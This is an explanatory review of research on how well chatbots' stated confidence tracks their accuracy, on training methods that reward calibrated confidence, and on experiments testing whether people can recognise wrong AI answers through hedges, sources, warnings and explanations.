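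A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have written it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report from earlier work that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer that appears as their own than in the same answer from a user. This agrees with the finding that Gemma revised an answer more readily when researchers attributed it to another model. Presenting an answer as someone else's in a new chat may therefore also help when asking a model how sure it is.

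Asking a model to consider what could be wrong with its answer before it states its confidence seems to help a little. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues tested this on a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, that they had trained only to answer correctly. On questions unlike those in its training, a written analysis of its uncertainty reduced its expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) from 0.46 to 0.39, which is still poor.

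Models tend to state their confidence in round numbers, whatever the wording. In LifeEval, 91.4% of the percentages from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, and several models gave only multiples of five. The difference between 85% and 87% is therefore unlikely to mean much.

More seriously, stated confidence clusters near the top of the scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had three small open models answer a large set of mathematics problems, sampling ten responses to each problem. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated confidence below 50%, and the wrong responses clustered at the same high values as the right ones. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) found that Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers to 1,000 trivia questions,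 although only 57.2% of them were right. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.554, about the same as the 0.56 for unprompted wording in Sadi and colleagues' test.

### What the percentage leaves out

The percentages Gemma wrote were a poor guide to its errors, and its internal activity contained much more information about them. Cacioli measured how widely Gemma's probabilities were spread over possible first tokens, and this measure had an AUROC of 0.701. Simple classifiers trained on Gemma's activations reached between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on which part of the model the activations came from.

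Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with the probabilities of the answer tokens in GPT-4o and two Llama models, and found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated. This seems to be the opposite of Cacioli's result, but Cacioli measured discrimination, not calibration, and Damani and colleagues' results show how far the two can differ. In their model trained only for correctness, the probability of the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, while stated confidence was at chance, with 0.50. Their ECEs were almost equally bad, at 0.36 and 0.37.

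Token probabilities are also a weaker guide to whether an answer is right when a model reasons in writing first. Once it has written that the answer must be C, the token "C" becomes very likely in the next line, whether or not the reasoning was sound. So even if chat apps displayed these probabilities, users could not rely on them alone to judge how likely an answer is to be right.

### Rewarding honest percentages

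If a model has useful information about its errors but doesn't express it, training might teach it to do so. Reasoning models usually learn by reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so stated confidence makes no difference. Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score for that answer:

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²,

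where *y* is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Answer | Usual reward | Reward with the Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stated at 90% | 1 | 0.99 |
| Right, stated at 30% | 1 | 0.51 |
| Wrong, stated at 30% | 0 | −0.09 |
| Wrong, stated at 90% | 0 | −0.81 |

The reward doesn't encourage a model to give deliberately wrong answers at 0% confidence, even though its percentages would then be perfectly accurate. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states a confidence of *q*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². This is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². Since *p*² increases with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

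Other proper scoring rules can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than a real attempt. The logarithmic score, for example, adds ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. With the usual reward of 1 for a right answer, an answer given at 50% confidence with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn 0. The Brier term avoids this problem because it never subtracts more than 1.

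Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model often had incomplete information. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: right | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
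|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the Brier term, the model answered about as accurately as with the usual reward, and its confidence became informative. The improvement in discrimination carried over almost completely to other subjects, but the improvement in calibration did not. The ECE there was 0.21, so confidence and accuracy still differed by 21 percentage points on average. Training with the usual reward had made calibration on those subjects worse than no training, which fits the earlier evidence that training for correct results makes models abstain less often.

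The model's confidence levels could also be inconsistent. The researchers asked it each question several times, averaged its confidence in each different answer, and added up the averages. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. The total stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on other question sets. Users can check for the same problem by repeating a question in separate chats. If a chatbot answers Leeds with 80% confidence in one chat and York with 70% in another, at least one percentage must be too high.

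### What can go wrong in calibration training

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with the same reward and found that its stated confidence still clustered at a few high values. During training, the ECE fell but the AUROC did not rise. The model seemed to be moving its percentages closer to its average accuracy without learning which answers were wrong. The hard-easy effect also remained after calibration training. On one hard set of problems, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

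They attribute this to how reinforcement learning explores. A model learns only from attempts it actually makes, so it can't find out that 30% would have been a better number if it never states 30%. If the model gives value *i* with probability π*ᵢ*, the pressure to give it more or less often is

π*ᵢ* × (average reward for value *i* − average reward for all values).

This pressure is tiny for a value that the model states once in 1,000 attempts, even if that value would earn a much higher reward.

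The reward did improve discrimination, although clustering limited the improvement. In the researchers' final comparison, the model trained with this reward had an average AUROC of 0.82 on eight sets of mathematics problems, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model.

To address this, they train the model to use more of the confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 responses to each problem and give each response a target confidence halfway between the share of responses that were right and that response's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, its right responses get a target of 70% and its wrong ones a target of 20%. The average target is then 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%, which matches the model's success rate. They train on equal numbers of responses for each target value, and use the wrong responses to teach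 low confidence without teaching their faulty reasoning.

Adding this step to training with the Brier term lowered the ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects. The AUROC rose to 0.86 on mathematics, but on other subjects it rose only from 0.69 to 0.71.

The scale on which a model learns to express confidence also matters. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, without the extra step, to say "low", "medium" or "high", the AUROC on mathematics was 0.74, compared with about 0.82 for percentages, probably because three labels can't express small differences. But on other subjects, the labels had a lower ECE than the percentages, 0.24 compared with 0.33.

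Cacioli's experiment shows how much the results of confidence training depend on the examples used. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and trained Gemma to state the share that were right as its confidence. His original plan included only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn false answers. This left almost no examples of low confidence, and the AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

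When Cacioli included all the questions, the AUROC rose to 0.774, but the model now gave its confidence as either 5% or 95% almost every time. Answers given at 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those at 5% were right 22.3% of the time. The percentages had become useful for separating right answers from wrong ones, but they would still have misled a user who took them literally. The model's accuracy also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Cacioli added this second experiment after the first one failed, and he describes it as exploratory.

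Others have also found that training a model to judge answers can make it worse at producing them. Yang and colleagues trained models to predict whether they could solve a problem. When the training examples contained only the correct prediction, the models kept on average 33.7% of their original performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science. With reinforcement learning, they kept nearly all of their original performance. In Damani and colleagues' work on mathematics, brief training on written examples improved calibration, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

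All these experiments used small open models. Developers of commercial models may have used similar methods, but without published calibration results, users can't tell how often their chatbot is right when its stated confidence is 80%. They can get a rough idea by asking it questions from their own field that they can already answer. If it is calibrated, about two of 20 answers given at 90% confidence should be wrong. Six or more wrong answers would be strong evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated model would make that many errors only about 1% of the time. The result holds only for questions of similar difficulty, and a fair test needs some that the model is likely to get wrong.

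## Can users tell a wrong answer by reading it?

Checking references, repeating a question and asking for a percentage all take effort, so many users will just read an answer and decide whether to believe it. Reading could in principle work better than relying on any single sign, because a reader can weigh the wording, the argument and their own knowledge of the subject together. Researchers have tested how closely people's trust matches the accuracy of answers and how often people accept wrong ones.

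### Readers compared with the model's own probabilities

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared readers' trust with the models' internal confidence, which users don't see. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. For the multiple-choice questions, internal confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true".

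The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States for two experiments. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 participants read explanations in the models' usual style.

| Model | Answers that were right | AUROC of internal confidence | AUROC of readers |
|---|---|---|---|
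| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Given one right and one wrong answer, a typical reader trusted the right one more only about 59% of the time (an AUROC of 0.59). A warning sign with the same AUROC might appear in 50% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones. If 20% of all answers were wrong, an answer with this sign would have a 28% chance of being wrong, and one without it a 16% chance. A sign as good as GPT-3.5's internal confidence might appear in 75% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones. An answer with that sign would then have a 43% chance of being wrong, and one without it an 8% chance.

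Readers also trusted the multiple-choice answers too much, often rating an answer's chance of being right as high when it was much lower.

These models are old, and the researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely. A more ordinary set of questions would give different figures. But if right and wrong answers look alike, we would expect readers to have trouble telling them apart. In Sadi and colleagues' test of more recent models, the certainty of the wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, so even a very attentive reader would have had little evidence of which answers were wrong.

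### What length and wording do to trust

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the text to find out what readers respond to. They had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of an answer, and paired each phrase with a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Without an explanation, the text was a single sentence of about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Another 179 people rated these answers.

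Readers trusted an answer more when the model sounded surer and when its explanation was longer, but longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of certainty, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had assigned the wording regardless of the model's confidence, so a guess was as likely to come with "I am sure" as a well-known fact. This is probably why both figures are slightly lower than in the first experiment.

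The researchers suggest that readers read explanations superficially and treat length as a sign of quality. They cite a similar result from scientific peer review, where people found longer reviews more persuasive even when the content was the same. Training may add to the problem, because if the people who rate a model's answers prefer longer explanations, the model learns to write them, and users then trust its answers more than they should.

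Readers judged answers better when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. The researchers reanalyzed the second experiment, keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability. For all three models, these ratings were closer to the model's true accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the first experiment.

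The result suggests that readers can use expressions of doubt if the model includes them when its confidence is low. However, the result comes from selecting ratings after they were collected, and no participant used a chatbot that always matched its wording to its confidence. People who did might learn to rely on the wording more or might stop noticing it.

Participants who recognised a doubtful answer could not always correct it, either. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. With GPT-3.5's help they got 51% of the questions right, compared with 52% for the model alone. When they overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

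The two models got about half of all these questions right. The published averages imply that participants rejected roughly 22% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones, so they had some sense of which answers to overrule. But they knew too little about the subjects to find better answers. Even in the subset where the wording matched the model's confidence, their own answers were no more accurate.

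### Wrong answers that readers could have worked out

Someone who has never studied physics can't be expected to correct a physics error. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles that require hardly any knowledge. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. A little arithmetic shows that the ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10 cents.

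In their first study, 359 people each solved seven such puzzles, and two thirds of them could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

Of two further studies, one added a time limit and the other added payment with feedback. In the table, each rejection of the chatbot's answer counts as a warning sign, and the AUROC is based on the share of wrong answers and the share of right answers that participants rejected. The table covers only the puzzles on which they consulted the chatbot.

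| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 20% | 7% | 0.56 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 25% | 20% | 0.53 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 28% | 33% | 0.48 |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 20% | 12% | 0.54 |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 42% | 8% | 0.67 |

In most conditions, people who could have checked the answer by reasoning were no better at spotting errors than people judging subjects they did not know. With a 30-second limit they did no better than chance, although some right answers may have been counted as rejected because people ran out of time.

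Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting a machine's answer with little scrutiny. The 79.8% figure overstates the harm from the wrong answers, because the chatbot gave the same wrong answers that people tend to reach on their own. Participants without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with one solved 31.5% when its answer was wrong, about 14 percentage points fewer. If the wrong answers affected only participants who consulted the chatbot, the drop was about 27 points on the puzzles where they did so. They would probably have been wrong anyway on most of the other puzzles where they consulted it.

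When the chatbot's answer was right, participants solved 71.0% of the puzzles. At these rates, they would have solved more puzzles without it only if it had been wrong more than about 64% of the time. So following a chatbot with little scrutiny can improve people's results, at least on puzzles that most people get wrong. But users also adopt nearly all of its errors and feel more confident. Average confidence was 65.3% without the chatbot and 77.0% with it, even though half of its answers were wrong.

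Payment and feedback made the largest difference. In the third study, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, about twice the rate of the other participants, but still followed more than half of them. They also rejected slightly fewer of its right answers. Because the researchers introduced payment and feedback together, the study can't show whether these participants did better because they tried harder or because they learned that this chatbot made mistakes.

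Warning readers about hallucinations can help them notice some errors they would otherwise miss. In an experiment with 419 people, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) found that such a warning lowered readers' ratings of slightly wrong and badly wrong answers but did not significantly change their ratings of correct ones.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A reader who can't judge an answer can still say "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people do this when a chatbot offers them an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

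The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would get them wrong. In the first experiment (Study 1a), participants could send each question to the live model. In the next three, anyone who asked for advice saw one of three answers the model had given earlier. In Study 1b, all three answers were wrong. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically.

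Some participants in Studies 2 to 4 earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining cost nothing. The table gives the share of questions that people declined or got right, with and without access to the AI's advice.

| Study | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
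| 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to AI advice almost never declined to answer, whether or not they had to ask for it. They also gave far fewer right answers. In Study 2, without payment, the share of right answers was 18 percentage points lower with AI than without it, so the advice must have led some people to give up answers they would have got right on their own.

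Their confidence rose anyway. On a scale from 0 to 100, unpaid participants in Study 2 averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. People without AI declined more questions and presumably reported little confidence when they did, but this could explain only a small part of the difference. Even if they had reported zero for every question they declined, their average on the questions they answered would have been only about 36.

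Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In Study 2, paid participants asked for advice on 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for unpaid participants, and got 17% of the questions right, compared with 10%. Payment in that study did not significantly change how often they declined to answer. In Study 3, where the researchers reminded people of the payment rule before each question, people with AI declined to answer 8% of the questions when paid for accuracy and 2% when not.

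Given the payment rule and the rates in Study 2, a paid participant without AI would have lost about 8 cents over the six questions, and one with AI about 38 cents. Both would have done better by declining every question.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's readiness to use the advice can't be sensible reliance on a good tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know that the questions had been chosen to make the model fail, and had little means of finding out. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all got the hardest question wrong but were often right on the others. Someone used to such models could reasonably expect a good answer about a famous film.

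The experiments therefore don't measure how often people accept wrong answers from a chatbot that is usually right, as the researchers acknowledge, but the people tested did not recognise these wrong answers by reading them. It is also unknown whether the drop in "I don't know" responses would be as large on other subjects, or when more than a few cents depends on the answer.

### The cues people go by

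People's reports of their own trust agree with these experiments. Aalborg University describes a study of 24 participants in which a chatbot's wording affected how much they trusted it. Participants found confident answers more credible, and after reading them more often chose the chatbot as their main source of information. But some reacted against too much confidence, especially when the chatbot could not back up its answer, and one said it felt honest when the chatbot wrote "I'm not sure".

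Expressions of doubt made the chatbot seem less competent to some participants and more honest to others. Both reactions can mislead. Hedged answers were wrong more often in Sadi and colleagues' test, so a reader who trusts an answer more because it sounds humble is favoring the answers more likely to be wrong. But most wrong answers had no hedge, so a reader who trusts every confident answer will miss most of the errors.

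*Why we believe chatbots*, an article on chatbot design, attributes users' trust to fluency, confidence and responsiveness rather than to accuracy and sources they can check. It draws on a psychological theory that people apply social habits to computers that behave like humans. Fluency may be some evidence of a person's competence, but a language model writes fluently whether or not it knows the facts.

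The table compares some of these cues with what researchers have measured.

| Cue | Effect on readers' trust | Link with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Confident wording | Raises it | Weak in ordinary answers (AUROC 0.56) |
| Longer explanation | Raises it | No improvement in readers' discrimination |
| Admission of doubt | Lowers it on average, but some readers see it as honest | Useful if the wording matches internal confidence |
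| Having sources | Missing support made some readers sceptical | Better if the reader checks them (AUROC 0.67) |

The last figure comes from Singh and Chandrasekhar's test, in which a reviewer looked up each reference.

### What subject knowledge adds

Someone who knows a subject can compare an answer with facts instead of judging its style, even if they don't know the exact answer. For example, a person who has never heard of a battle may still know that the general named in the answer had died ten years earlier. This should make experts much better at finding errors, but few studies have measured by how much.

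People's opinion of their own expertise is a poor guide to how well they can spot a wrong answer. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how many questions on each topic they expected to get right themselves. When judging answers from GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half right had an AUROC of 0.600, and the others 0.579, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups' ratings of the answers were also equally far from the model's true accuracy. But hardly any participants were specialists. The median participant expected to score between 30% and 45%, depending on the topic, and a test of experts could give a very different result.

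*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared how evaluators at three levels of expertise assessed physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to questions about medication. The beginner found factual errors in 32 of ChatGPT's 70 answers, the advanced evaluator in 23 and the expert in 39. In the physicians' answers, they found 4, 5 and 12, respectively.

The expert found the most errors in both sets, including errors in at least seven ChatGPT answers that the beginner had passed. But the advanced evaluator found fewer errors in ChatGPT's answers than the beginner did. The evaluators' agreement about which answers contained errors was 0.486, where 1 is full agreement, which the researchers considered insufficient. Some of the 32 answers the beginner flagged may have been correct, because the counts don't separate real errors from false alarms. With so few evaluators, the differences may reflect how strict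 each person was as well as how much they knew.

Intelligence and habits of thought can help users spot a wrong answer when the question contains everything needed to answer it. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were much less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. The odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust in AI. Reasoning ability is less useful for questions about obscure facts, such as someone's birthday, because users can't work out the answer by thinking.

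The people who most need an answer are least able to judge it, because they already know fewer of the answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, with the errors spread evenly between questions the reader can already answer and those they can't. A specialist who already knows 70% of the answers will catch 14 errors and accept 86 answers, of which 7% are wrong. A beginner who knows 10% will catch two errors and accept 98 answers, of which 18% are wrong.

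In practice, the specialist's advantage may be smaller than this. Models make more errors about rarely documented facts, which people are also less likely to know. A specialist who knows 70% of the answers overall may therefore know far fewer than 70% of those the chatbot gets wrong. Specialists also ask harder questions than beginners, and the chatbot is more likely to get those wrong. They can spot mistakes most easily on ordinary questions in their field, but the chatbot makes fewer mistakes on those.

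Knowledge also affects what users ask and how they use the reply. Machine Learning for Science (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which chatbots alone gave the right medical answer almost 95% of the time. People using the same chatbots got it right less than 35% of the time, no better than people without them. Users may have left out important details or misunderstood the advice. Failure to spot the chatbots' errors can't explain most of the gap, since the chatbots made few errors when tested alone. Someone with medical training would presumably know which symptoms to mention and notice if the reply ignored one.

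Users may not realise how many errors they miss. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) compared novices with people skilled at using AI across about 27,000 chatbot conversations. The skilled users attempted harder tasks and had more failures, but their failures tended to be visible, and they more often recovered at least partly. Novices more often had conversations that seemed to end successfully but had in fact failed.

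Either skill with AI or knowledge of the subject can lead a user to question an answer that someone else would accept. A user who misses a chatbot's errors may conclude that it is reliable and check it less. Personal experience is therefore better evidence of a chatbot's accuracy on questions where the user later learned the right answer than on questions where the reply only seemed convincing.

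## What helps users catch a wrong answer?

People who only read an answer are poor at spotting errors. Developers can help by displaying sources, marking doubtful passages or adding a warning, and users can also change how they check. Any of these may lead people to reject right answers as well as wrong ones, so a fair test has to measure both.

### Why a wrong explanation convinces

In an early test, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to each judge whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims, half of them true, to fool anyone who checked them. The researchers split the participants into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. The second also saw Wikipedia passages, the third saw an explanation by ChatGPT, the fourth saw both, and the fifth saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim.

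ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, worked from the same passages. Each single explanation included a verdict, and 78% of the verdicts were right. The table shows the share of claims that people judged correctly, split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right. The claims are split the same way for the groups that never saw the verdict.

| What people saw | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
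|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people judged claims about equally well with passages (73% correct) and with explanations (74%), compared with 59% when they saw the claim alone. They took much less time with explanations, at 1.0 minutes per claim instead of 2.5. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than chance.

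A wrong explanation can mislead because the model supplies false details that fit the verdict. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager, when he actually ranks fifth. When the researchers told ChatGPT to argue that the claim was true, it wrote that, according to Wikipedia, he ranks third. A reader who doesn't know the ranking sees a correct number of wins, a respectable source and a firm conclusion, and nothing that contradicts them. Participants often said an explanation convinced them because it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was faulty. Others trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

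Showing people arguments on both sides helped with this problem, since ChatGPT's argument against the Torre claim gave the correct rank. But it also made them doubt correct verdicts, because ChatGPT could argue convincingly for the wrong side. At the rates in the table, showing both arguments works better than showing a single explanation only if that explanation is wrong more than 40% of the time.

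Showing people the explanation along with the passages did not clearly improve on showing the passages alone. People took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently did not skip the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they judged only 43% of the claims correctly, compared with 54% for passages alone. The groups were small, so this difference may be due to chance. When the search missed some of the necessary evidence, both ChatGPT and the participants made more mistakes.

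### Less trust or better-placed trust

Microsoft (2024) defines appropriate reliance on AI as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. If a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, an aid should help the user accept the 80 and reject the 20. Getting the user to reject more answers of every kind is not enough, because some of the rejected answers will be right.

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
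|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 72 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| Less trust overall | 54 | 26 | 12 | 8 |
| Better-placed trust | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

In the second row, the user has become more suspicious of everything and accepts a quarter fewer answers of both kinds. The user now rejects twice as many wrong answers, but 18% of the accepted answers are still wrong. In the third row, only 10% of the accepted answers are wrong, and the user accepts as many right answers as in the first row.

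Real aids usually make users both less trusting overall and somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The arguments for and against, for example, reduced people's agreement with ChatGPT's wrong verdicts by about a third and with its right ones by about a sixth. Rejecting a right answer matters less if the user then looks it up and finds that it was right.

### "I'm not sure, but"

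A hedge adds only a few words to an answer. To find out whether it helps, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups:

- One group saw AI answers without hedges.
- One saw answers of which half began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me".
- One saw answers of which half began with a general hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".
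- One saw no AI answers.

All participants could search the web. The AI answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose the questions so that half of its answers were wrong. They added hedges regardless of whether an answer was right, so a hedge didn't indicate whether to trust it. The group that saw first-person hedges nevertheless got 73% of the questions right, compared with 64% for the group that saw no hedges. The group that saw general hedges got 68% right, which was not significantly different from either figure.

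The hedges probably worked by making people check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. The next table gives the share of questions people got right. The figures are estimates from a statistical model, and the researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
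| No hedges on any answer | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, answer without hedge | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, answer with hedge | 89% | 52% |
| General group, answer without hedge | 95% | 33% |
| General group, answer with hedge | 83% | 48% |
| No AI answer | 78% | 65% |

A first-person hedge raised users' scores by eight points when the answer was wrong and lowered them by three when it was right. At those rates, adding hedges at random helps overall only if more than about 26% of the answers are wrong. For general hedges, the threshold is about 43%. Hedges should help more if they match the model's internal confidence, because people would then do most of their extra checking on doubtful answers.

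Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording matters and that first-person hedges have a stronger effect, but their evidence is mixed. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of hedge, and within each group, only the general hedge significantly reduced agreement with the answer it introduced. First-person hedges did make people less willing to use the system in future, which gives developers a reason to avoid them.

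The strength of the wording has a much clearer effect. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 88% of the time when it began "I'm sure it's". A chatbot that uses such phrases badly can lead many users to accept wrong answers or reject right ones.

### Sources and visible contradictions

Most chatbot answers come with an explanation, and many now come with links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the two separately. The 308 participants each got eight difficult questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented chatbot called Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

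| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 0.45 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 0.48 |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 0.53 |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 0.52 |

When people saw an answer without an explanation or links, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This is because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer tended to be more plausible. Adding an explanation increased trust in both right and wrong answers. Adding links increased trust in right answers and reduced it in wrong ones, but people were still little better than chance at telling them apart.

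Whether links work better with or without an explanation depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If one answer in five were wrong and people behaved as they did in this study, they would get about 69% of answers right with both an explanation and links, and 65% with links alone. Links alone would be better only if more than about 43% of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Most participants (189 of the 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people got 37% of the questions right if they opened a link and 24% if they didn't. They chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be due to differences between people who click and people who don't. Those who opened a link still accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. False or irrelevant links could have led people to accept even more wrong answers by making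 them seem credible.

Some of Theta's errors were visible in the text itself. Its wrong answer about Brazil included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at about half. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves in this way. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones.

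Kim and colleagues did not create these contradictions deliberately, and the three questions may have differed in other ways. No explanation of a right answer contained a contradiction, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate from the study. But Si and colleagues similarly found that when people correctly overruled a wrong explanation, their most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called it false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then wrote that he had died in Massachusetts and that his grave was in New York. Readers need no outside source to check whether an answer's details support its conclusion, yet most of Theta's readers missed or ignored a contradiction.

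### Warnings, highlights and hints

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three other aids in a randomised experiment with 400 people. Participants solved logic problems from an American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar from photographs. They answered each question alone, then answered again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, which could be good or bad. One group saw the advice with a disclaimer, another saw it with uncertain words highlighted, and a third got guidance that did not state the answer outright. A fourth group saw ordinary advice.

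The aids reduced people's reliance on bad advice, but they generally reduced reliance on good advice too. The one exception was the disclaimer, on the logic problems. The warning in *Fakes of Varying Shades* also mainly affected trust in wrong answers. A simple warning may help with some tasks, but readers can't use it to work out which answer is wrong.

Highlighting had the least effect of the three. One difficulty is that it marks words where the model's choice was uncertain, which can happen when there are two ways to phrase a fact the model has learned well. People were better at relying on their own judgment when the advice did not state the answer, but they took considerably longer. Bo and colleagues also found that people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

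Highlighting may work better if it also helps the reader decide what to do. For *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people read long answers and mark whatever seemed doubtful. Both very specific details and vague ones made them suspicious. One participant could not tell whether they were uncertain about a passage.

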